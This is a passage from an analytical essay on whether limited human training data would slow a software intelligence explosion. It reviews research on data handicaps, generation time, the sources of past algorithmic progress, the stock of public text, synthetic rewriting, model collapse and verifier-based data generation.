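The stronger the acceleration would otherwise be, the faster the handicap from limited data has to grow to cancel it. In the example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 31%, so the handicap would have to grow by 31% per doubling. With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling raises the growth rate by only about 3.5%. In that model, a handicap that built up to 41% over ten doublings would end the acceleration, but one that started at 41% and stayed there would not.

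Davidson expects a constant handicap because the lab has no stock of superhuman examples to draw on at either step. That is true, but replacing the missing examples may not take the same amount of compute each time. Training a more capable system might require harder problems and longer solutions, which would take more compute per example. Or better AI might produce the examples with less compute, in which case the handicap would shrink.

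In the formulas above, when better algorithms stretch the data in full proportion, a one-off drop in useful data lowers capability by the same percentage from then on. The loss keeps growing if data is a complement in fixed supply. Starting from A = 1 and D = 1, capability is 5.5 times lower at A = 10 than if data had kept pace with algorithms, and about 50 times lower at A = 100. Davidson's claim therefore assumes that the supply of useful data is *not* fixed, because AI systems will be able to make more of it as they improve.

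A handicap could also grow for a while and then level off. If it stopped growing after the third step in the example, the next two steps would take 8 and 5.3 months, and the acceleration would resume two years late. This may better describe what Davidson calls the paradigm tax, the ability AI loses when research moves to methods people have written nothing about. The tax would grow as AI systems replaced more of the familiar methods, until the systems learned to master new ones without a large human literature.

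Davidson also describes how the effect could be reversed. Data quality may already have been getting harder to improve for years as labs approached the human-quality ceiling. If so, this growing difficulty slowed past software progress, and estimates of r based on that progress are too low for the period after labs pass the ceiling, when the difficulty stops growing. Progress would then accelerate more than forecasters expect. He leans towards expecting a single slowdown at the ceiling instead, because he sees a fairly sharp difference between extracting good data from people and constructing it from scratch.

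### What if every generation has to wait for people?

So far the handicap has been a percentage, but collecting human data might instead add a fixed number of months to each step, because experts do not work faster when AI does. If it adds three months, the steps of 12, 8 and 5.3 months become 15, 11 and 8.3. Later steps approach three months but never go below it. The delay therefore grows as a percentage of the original step, from 25% for the first to 56% for the third.

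Ord shows that such a minimum rules out the most extreme kind of growth. In the usual equations, any r above 1 produces a vertical asymptote, a date by which A would rise past every finite level. Nobody working on these models seems to expect that literally. The equations treat feedback as continuous, while real AI systems improve in discrete rounds. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, quickly enough that all the rounds together take a finite time. The gains from these rounds must also add up without limit, but they don't have to get larger.

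If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the gains are. Applying this to human data is an inference, because Ord mentions training data only as a possible ceiling on capability, not as a cause of delay. But the result would follow if every generation needed months of fresh human data collection.

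In a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. The example concerns hardware, but the arithmetic is the same for software. If no doubling can take less than three months, because people need that long to supply new data, the first four doublings take 45 months and every later one takes three. Speed then grows steadily at sixteenfold a year instead of becoming infinite.

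Some generations might not need new human data. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to months for pretraining and decades for new chip-making machines. Only some of these involve people supplying data. A company could also collect data for the next model while still training the current one, except for data that people can choose only after seeing where the current one fails. Ord also expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else in the process changes.

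A minimum generation time limits how often AI systems improve, but not how much they improve each time. With four generations a year, doubling software efficiency each time gives the sixteenfold annual growth in the example, not much faster than Ho's best guess of tenfold for software progress today. If the gains grew from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, software would become 1,024 times as efficient within the year. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but with no vertical asymptote, as the default form of explosive growth once models include the length of the loop.

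## How much past software progress came from using human data better?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion start from how fast software has improved. Some, like Eth and Davidson's at Forethought, count data as software, so they extrapolate past gains from data as well as from algorithms. That is reasonable if labs can keep improving their data at the same pace. But if most of the gains came from picking the best pages out of a web crawl, which a lab can only do once, the past trend would be a poor guide to future progress.

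The models themselves also seem to have changed too little to explain the trend. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the newer methods should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a better design, which for example sends each token through only part of the network, but Ho doubts that changes like this add up to a factor of a million. He considers two other explanations: better data, and a handful of algorithms that become more valuable as compute grows.

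### Training old models on new data

Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the first explanation, made in August 2025. Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. For example, he compares two open models, Llama 2 and the more recent Qwen3, which have practically identical architectures, though Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that people test. He likens the models to two children with the same aptitude, only one of whom has spent years preparing for the exam. He also notes that AI companies pay experts large sums to write questions, answers and worked reasoning.

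Millidge was writing from experience and admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He suggested testing where the gains came from by training an old and a new model recipe on old and new data, using the same compute.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and one public dataset. They trained combinations of the two from scratch, using up to 10^19 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute), and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by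 a factor of 3.7.

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, comes from a crawl of the whole web, and its makers used an AI classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Most of the measured progress therefore came from collecting more of the web and choosing better pages from it.

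Better data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. Patel and Han fitted a simple formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score, and it explained 88% of the variation between combinations. The other 12% mixes interactions with noise, since they trained each combination only once for this comparison. However, changing both the data and the recipe cut the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold.

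The factor of 12 also depends on the benchmarks. A dataset called the Pile, which includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmark questions mostly test knowledge of ordinary English web prose. The Pile might well have done better on a test of law or programming. Some of the gain from UltraFineWeb may likewise come from its resemblance to the benchmarks.

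Patel and Han also didn't test expert work or synthetic data, which Millidge mostly had in mind. Most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They measured the kind of data progress that is most likely to run out, and their result is weak evidence about the kinds on which AI companies now spend billions.

### Do larger models gain as much?

The largest models in the experiment used about one ten-millionth of the compute of a current frontier model, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts at 10^26 FLOP. Patel and Han acknowledge that better data might matter less at frontier scale. Bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model has room for it as well as the good text.

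*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives evidence for this. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough passes over the data. Large models also learned something useful from extra pages whose words were in random order.

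Using larger samples, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is roughly ten thousand times the compute of a current training run, so filtering would still help a lab with a fixed stock of today's chips. But filtering saves compute without adding any information to the text, and a lab with enough compute would do better to keep the pages that the filter removes.

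Replications of GPT-2 give another estimate. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* discusses those by Andrej Karpathy, who matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common-sense sentence completion. Karpathy used fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, against an estimated 100 billion for the original. For the smallest version, the saving was about tenfold. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, which is inefficient. Gundlach guesses that better data alone saved a factor of 2 to 4. If we include better decisions about how much data to use and how often to repeat it, he guesses the saving was 10 or more at some scales. This moved him away from the view that most progress comes from improvements in data, though he has more sympathy for it on specialised benchmarks.

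Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at a newer replication of GPT-2 that cost 600 times less than the original. He suggests that better data might account for a factor of 8, better learning algorithms for 5, cheaper hardware for 6 and more efficient code for 2.5. These are guesses he chose so that they multiply to 600.

The estimates for web data since 2019 range from about twofold to a little over tenfold. That is a large share of the progress in small models, but far less than a factor of a million. If Ho's guess about the overall pace is right, most of the progress came from other sources, such as synthetic data, expert data, training after pretraining, or algorithms that work better at scale.

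### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Much of the evidence on algorithms comes from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. Extrapolated over nine years, this is a 22,000-fold gain.

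In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and by extrapolation it reaches 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

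The other innovation whose value grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. It replaced a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, and Gundlach and colleagues credit the change with a further 3.7-fold gain. Counted in doublings, the two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. The other innovations they include together add only a factor of 2.6.

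This suggests that fixed compute would limit progress. Each time labs bought more chips, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew, even if nobody improved the Transformer. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline would count that growth as new algorithmic progress. In a software intelligence explosion, where the chips are fixed, this part of the trend would stop. Forethought's notes use figures from an earlier version of the same work to estimate the size of the effect. By that estimate, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Even at fixed compute, most of the progress came from a single switch to the Transformer.

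The Chinchilla rule requires more human data than Kaplan's rule. A lab with ten times the compute would use about 1.9 times as much text under Kaplan's rule and about 3.5 times as much under the Chinchilla rule. So labs could get one of the two largest gains in the study only because they could find more text to train on.

The total is very uncertain. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to 2023 budgets means multiplying the compute by many thousands. Changing the difference between the two architectures' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and some methods of calculation give a wider range.

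The study is also not evidence that data contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, because losses on different datasets are hard to compare. They took their figure for data from earlier research, which found that most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency. They cite Patel and Han's result as a sign that newer datasets could matter more. Loss may also be the wrong measure. Ryan Greenblatt suggests in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that better data might improve performance on real tasks much more than it improves loss.

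Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. He notes that AI improved over the year before his review even though training compute didn't grow much, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale do.

### When better software makes data go further

A shortage of data matters much less if past software progress was mostly data-augmenting. The main evidence that it was also comes from Ho and colleagues. Leaving out a constant, their model of loss is

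L = a/N^p + b/D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are constants. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little data. They assume that better software acts as if it increased N, D or both by a fixed percentage each year, then estimate the two percentages from the 231 models.

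Their central estimates imply that each year, software made the same data go about 2.5 times as far but made a model of a given size act as if it were only 6% larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so the two gains together are equivalent to about 2.6 times as much compute each year, close to the headline figure. On these numbers, nearly all the progress came from making data go further. At that rate, a lab with a fixed stock of human text would in effect have 2.5 times as much text after one year and about 100 times as much after five.

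But the statistical support for this is very weak. Neither of the two rates is statistically significant. The data are enough to estimate roughly how fast the two grew together, but not how much each contributed, because raising the estimate for one lowers it for the other. Ho now calls the finding "pretty weak evidence", and says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to model size instead.

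Ho and colleagues point out that their method can't separate better data from better use of data, so even a precise estimate wouldn't show how much progress came from using data better. Suppose a 2023 model learns as much from one billion tokens as a 2022 model did from 2.5 billion. If the gain came from a better learning algorithm, the lab can apply it to any text, including text it already has, which would loosen the limit from human data. If it came from choosing better pages, the lab has used up part of a finite supply of good pages, which would bring the limit closer. The method would measure the same gain in both cases.

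In the same study's comparison of a 2012 language model with GPT-3, larger models account for 49% of the improvement, larger datasets for 32%, better data efficiency for 17% and better parameter efficiency for 2%. So additional text, most of which people wrote, contributed more than software progress (the two efficiency gains, 19% together).

### Sorting the stock faster

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has replied to Patel and Han that many past improvements in datasets look easy to automate. An AI researcher could propose a new filter, train small models with and without it, and keep it if the scores improve, all without waiting for a person to write anything. Patel and Han accept that their result is compatible with data progress speeding up a lot once AI does the research.

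This seems right for filtering, but Mohri and colleagues found that a filter can help a small model and hurt a large one, so an automated lab couldn't rely on small tests alone. It would need larger experiments, which use scarce compute, or a good way to predict how results change with scale.

The more important problem is that selecting text faster doesn't increase the amount of text available. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year. If better selection of existing text could still yield another tenfold gain, achieving it would take about five and a half years at that pace, or under seven months for a lab that worked ten times as fast. That burst of progress might be enough to produce better AI researchers, but it couldn't keep an acceleration going by itself.

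After that, the lab would have to enlarge the stock to keep improving its data. It could pay people to produce more, record more of what they do, or have AI systems write new material. Whether AI-written material really adds to the stock is a separate question.

Some data techniques do neither. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed only 3% of the training compute. Estimates of software progress often count this as a huge gain in efficiency because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A lab could use distillation to run many more AI researchers on the same chips, which would strengthen the loop, but it would not get a more capable model than the best one it already had.

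### What this does to r and the forecast

If a fifth of past progress came from a source that has since run out, the same growth in research effort now yields a fifth less progress, so r is a fifth lower. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, so losing more than a sixth of the progress would bring it below 1. In Patel and Han's experiment, data contributed well over half of the progress. We can't apply that share directly, since Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate for image recognition, but a much smaller share would be enough to bring r below 1. Moving the people who worked on filters to algorithms would give a one-off boost but wouldn't restore r.

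If the gains came from learning more from each token, as in the previous section's most favourable case, scarce data is no reason to lower r.

The importance of scale lowers r for a different reason. Lengthening the doubling time from 7 months to 13 cuts the rate of progress by almost half, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.65. This reduction is probably too large, because Davidson and Houlden have already made a deduction for fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the effect lowers the chance of an explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. A company that compares this spring's methods with last autumn's, at similar compute, would not count the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. This is a good answer for estimates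 based on companies' internal measurements, but most published estimates compare models many years apart.

Larger compute budgets could also raise the forecast. Forethought suggests in its notes that they may make new kinds of algorithms worth finding, so an explosion that started with far more compute than labs have today might have more improvements available than past progress indicates.

The more of past progress that came from better data, the less it depended on growing compute. Ho raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone could drive an explosion. But a lab would then depend more on its ability to keep making good data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring the role of data directly, and randomly assigning researchers compute budgets to see how much their output depends on compute.

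All these estimates may not describe recent progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the prediction error that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on code from the company's own codebase. Since early 2026 that error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. We can't tell from the trend alone how much of this came from data, algorithms or compute.

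Ho's forecast, which predates those figures, combines several of these corrections. Many estimates of r assume that software improves threefold a year, and using his tenfold figure instead would make them several times higher. Accounting for the role of growing compute lowers them again, by an amount nobody has measured well. After making these corrections, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before, mainly because of compute. He gives about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within one year.

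## Can a fixed stock of human text teach AI more?

Better filtering can't add to the stock of human text. How long the stock lasts depends on its size and on how much more a model could learn from the same text.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate for Epoch AI that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They multiplied the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page to get about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion. Finally, they treated training on the same text several times as equivalent to having up to five times as much text, so the 300 trillion estimate includes the benefit of repetition.

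If training runs keep growing and labs follow the Chinchilla rule, a single run will need the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. But labs often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The date moves to 2027 if they use five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times. Some labs may already be close to using the whole stock. Patel estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

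These dates have moved before. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same pages more than once. So the usable stock grew severalfold without any new writing.

Enlarging the stock would be much harder. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media platforms would delay its exhaustion by about a year and a half, even if labs could overcome the privacy and legal problems. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

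### What happens when the text stops growing?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and as much compute as anyone wanted. They chose the question because the compute that labs spend on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, and web text by about 3%. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With well-chosen settings, the loss followed

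L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. A model ten times larger still would reach 3.43, and after that extra size makes almost no difference. At a loss of 3.43, the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it had to choose among 31 equally likely ones.

More text lowers this floor. Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the floor follows A/D^α + E, where D is the amount of text, A is a constant, and α is between 0.23 and 0.24. E, between 1.89 and 1.96, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The table illustrates this with α = 0.235 and E = 1.9.

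| Effective amount of text | Loss floor | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens | 3.43 | 31 |
| 10 times as much | 2.79 | 16 |
| 100 times as much | 2.42 | 11 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.20 | 9 |

A training method that made each token as useful as ten would lower the floor from 3.43 to 2.79, just as ten times as much text would. No increase in model size could do this. Each further tenfold gain removes about 42% of the remaining gap between the floor and E. The last two rows are far outside the range of the experiments, so the overall pattern is more reliable than their exact values.

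Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla scaling law to make a similar calculation for the whole stock of human text. If the text stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens while models keep growing, performance levels off at the point it would have reached with about 100 times more compute and a growing stock of text.

### Repeating the text and training differently

The easiest way to get more out of a fixed stock of text is to train on it again. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites the finding that repeating the same text for up to four passes works almost as well as using fresh text for each pass. With more passes, the model eventually starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting other text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, saw this after only three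 passes with a 3-billion-parameter model and 5 billion tokens.

Stronger regularisation postpones the problem. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. Their models could then make 8 to 16 passes over the text, and larger models once again did better than smaller ones. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach the same floor.

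Ensembling, or training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions, gave a further gain. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the text, and models with different random starting points learn different ones. Regularisation and ensembling together had the same effect as training on 5.17 times as much text, but that figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble in the experiments, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text. The gain was about as large at 1.6 billion tokens as at 200 million, which is some reason to expect it at larger scales.

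Multipliers from different studies are hard to compare because they use different baselines. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) counts "effective tokens", the amount of fresh text that would give the same result in a single pass. Kim and colleagues compare their methods with a standard recipe that already repeats its text, so their gains are in addition to those from repetition.

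They also report a 17.5-fold gain from further training of an existing model on maths pages. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, outperformed a single model trained on 73 billion, but the single model used older settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repetition raised a single model's average score from 30.6 to 35.8, and ensembling raised it to 40.6. About half of the improvement therefore came from smaller batches and repetition, which might have helped the 73-billion-token model too.

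All this takes a lot of compute. If each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models makes 16 passes over the text, as the study's tuning rule implies, the ensemble uses roughly 10,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would assign to 200 million tokens. Distilling the ensemble into one small model avoids most of the compute needed to run the ensemble, but a lab still has to train it first. When Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight, the small model kept 83% of the improvement.

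A few methods save both text and compute. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which a model first trained on patterns from simple grid simulations, which contain no human data. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the model better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

### Having a model rewrite the text

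A language model can also rewrite each page as an encyclopaedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts stay the same, but the wording and order change, so a model trained on these versions has to learn more than one sequence of words.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 300-million-parameter model could learn more from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, wrote up to 32 versions of every page. Training on the original and rewritten pages worked as well as having 1.48 times as much human text, and the gain levelled off at about 32 versions. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. The best method, which inserted passages into the original page explaining how each part led to the next, raised it to 1.80.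 They measured these gains on ordinary web text, so the model was not just getting better at the rewritten style.

However, Llama was trained on trillions of tokens that the small model was not, and the rewritten pages could have passed on some of that knowledge. In that case, the experiment used much more than 200 million tokens of human text. Kim and colleagues reply that a model five times larger gained even more from the same rewritten pages. If the pages helped only because Llama had more knowledge than the model trained on them, a more capable model should have gained less.

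Roberts and colleagues deal with this problem more directly. For each model they trained, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they built a rewriter of the same size from the same 5 billion tokens. The only outside help was 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model, which they used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. At every size, a mixture of original and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the original text alone. As they increased the 3-billion-parameter model's compute eightfold, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71%. Their compute figures include the rewriting, which adds about two-thirds to the compute for each rewritten token, but not the training of the rewriter. They don't say how much extra human text would have produced the same gain.

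*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports a larger test of a related method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. The model learns from pairs of similar documents in its own training text how to write a new document on the theme of an existing one. At up to 6 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the method gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much fresh text would have given.

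Studies disagree about how much of the mixture should be synthetic. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tried shares from 10% to 90% and got the best results between 60% and 80%, but still found human web text essential for common sense and variety of language. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than a thousand models, which put the best share near 30% and found that rewritten text alone did worse than human text. Their own results suggest that the best share depends on compute and subject. When human text was plentiful, the best share for general web text rose from under 10% at small compute budgets to 32% at the largest. For maths and code it reached 100%, probably because the rewriter was trained on better maths and code than the web sample contained.

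It is also unclear whether rewriting still helps very large models. Roberts and colleagues cite another study, which predicts that paraphrases will stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. They answer with a 22-billion-parameter model that did better with rewritten text than without. But they trained it with plenty of human text available and a rewriter that had used ten times as much compute, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a frontier lab ran out of human text.

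### Why doesn't training on AI text make models worse?

A fixed stock of human text can teach AI more. Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety that can occur when each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation wrote. Suppose one of a million human documents mentions an obscure fact, and a model learns to reproduce everything at the correct frequency. If the model then writes a million documents, on average one will mention the fact, but there is a 37% chance that none will. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

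Even if the second model learns the fact, the third may miss it by chance. After ten generations, about 84% of such facts would be gone, and the rest would appear about six times as often as they should. The text becomes more uniform even when no model makes a mistake, and real models also make mistakes that later models learn.

If every generation of models also trains on the original human documents, a fact that one model happens to leave out of its text is still there for the next to learn. Mistakes in the generated text also have less influence, because each model still sees what people wrote. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human text reduced the damage from training on model output.

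In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it write new text, and trained a second model of the same size on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The second model beat the first and roughly matched the 3.43 floor for a single model of any size.

This is possible because the first model, though it knew nothing beyond the original text, hadn't learned everything in it. The second model could learn what the first had learned and also find patterns the first had missed, much like an ensemble of two. In the 2026 experiments, large ensembles of these second-generation models did no better than large ensembles of ordinary ones, which supports this explanation. Rewriting did improve on a large ensemble, though Llama's outside knowledge may be part of the reason.

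These experiments involve only a round or so of new text, with the human originals still in the mixture. They show that collapse is avoidable under those conditions, but an explosion would involve a long chain of generations, and the gains from one round may not continue into the next.

### How little text could be enough?

People learn language from far fewer words than AI does. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Kim and colleagues happened to use the same amount. A frontier model trains on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much.

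The usable part of the public web contains as much language as 250,000 to a million childhoods, which suggests that labs have already collected enough data for an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person. But Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and thinks labs have mostly given them more and better data. Davidson, who is more optimistic about an explosion, also says in the Forethought essay that the size of any improvement is unclear. Ho and colleagues estimate that data goes 2.5 times as far each year, which would count against Patel's view, but their estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

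*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is mostly unfair to compare how much data humans and AI models need to learn. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. In one experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when researchers disguised the objects and surfaces. Children also learn words alongside sights, sounds and touch, and that experience could amount to as many tokens as a frontier model's training set.

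Patel accepts that the senses raise the total, but only to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave a gap of roughly a thousandfold. He and Byrnes, who replied to the LessWrong essay, point out that people who are blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory data. Patel also doubts that evolution supplies the missing training, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning algorithm, but that would support the idea that a better algorithm is possible.

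Larger models would close only a small part of the gap. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the text used by an equally capable model with the usual ratio of size to data. According to the LessWrong essay, other methods, such as letting a model learn from imagined experience, are likely to bring progress, but most of them use more compute for each real example.

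The exact size of the gap may not matter much, because even a thousandfold gap is far larger than the gains of about 1.5 to 5 times in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The human example is good evidence that much better learning is possible, but it gives little indication of how long automated researchers would take to achieve it.

### Does the loop need more text at all?

Davidson argues that limited human data is not a brake on a software intelligence explosion. He defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so the loop in which AI improves AI software "doesn't rely on increasing the data quantity at all". He also says that researchers can use the same data in each experiment, in response to the possible objection that past progress required ever more experiments and therefore ever more data. He concedes that a shortage of text already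 reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs.

He is right about experiments, but "less compute and less data" combines two kinds of progress that can happen separately. Faster code lets a lab train a larger model on the same chips, but it doesn't help the model learn more from each page. If all software progress were like this, the lab would eventually reach the floor.

A software intelligence explosion could still make a lot of progress before it ran out of human text. Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to need the whole stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or roughly 500 times the compute of a current frontier model. If better software had exactly the same effect as more compute, a lab following the Chinchilla rule could make its training 500 times as efficient before it needed more text than exists. That would take about two years and eight months at Ho's estimated pace of tenfold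 a year. In an explosion that made software 100,000 times as efficient, the lab would reach this limit a little over halfway through, counting in factors of ten. Larger models could then bring some further progress before performance levelled off.

A lab that used a hundred times as many tokens per parameter could achieve at most a fivefold gain. It could switch to larger models that need less text, but these need more compute to run, so the same chips would support fewer AI researchers.

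Beyond that point, progress would depend on learning more from each token. In the earlier example where algorithms improved data efficiency more slowly than compute efficiency, acceleration could last only if each tenfold gain in compute efficiency came with at least a 4.7-fold gain in data efficiency. The 5.17-fold gain from regularisation and ensembling would be enough for one tenfold step, and the lab would need another gain of about the same size for the next.

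The lab would also have to make these improvements with a fixed number of chips. Kim and colleagues deliberately ignored how much compute their methods used, and an ensemble that uses thousands of times more compute to save some text would slow down a lab that has no spare chips. The results from Roberts and colleagues are more encouraging, because rewriting helped even when they counted the compute it used. Davidson's argument holds for the early part of an explosion even if software only saves compute. For the later part, it depends on automated researchers finding methods that save text without using up the compute they have gained.

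## Can AI produce better training data than human experts can?

When a model rewrites a web page, the lab has no outside check on whether the new version is better. In some fields, it can add one. A model may solve a hard programming problem only twice in a hundred attempts, but if a test suite identifies those two, the lab has two correct solutions that no person wrote. If the lab trains on them, the next version of the model will succeed more often.

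### How a verifier turns compute into training data

A verifier is a procedure that scores an answer without a person judging it, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. In the training loop, a person or an AI system proposes a task, the model produces many answers, and the verifier scores them. The lab then trains the model on the answers that passed, or uses reinforcement learning to make successful approaches more likely and failed ones less likely. The improved model moves on to harder tasks.

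Suppose a lab has 1,000 tasks, and each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success. If the model attempts every task 64 times, it produces about 3,200 correct answers, and 96% of the tasks have at least one. At lower success rates the yield falls quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 20 |
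| 1% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 100,000 |

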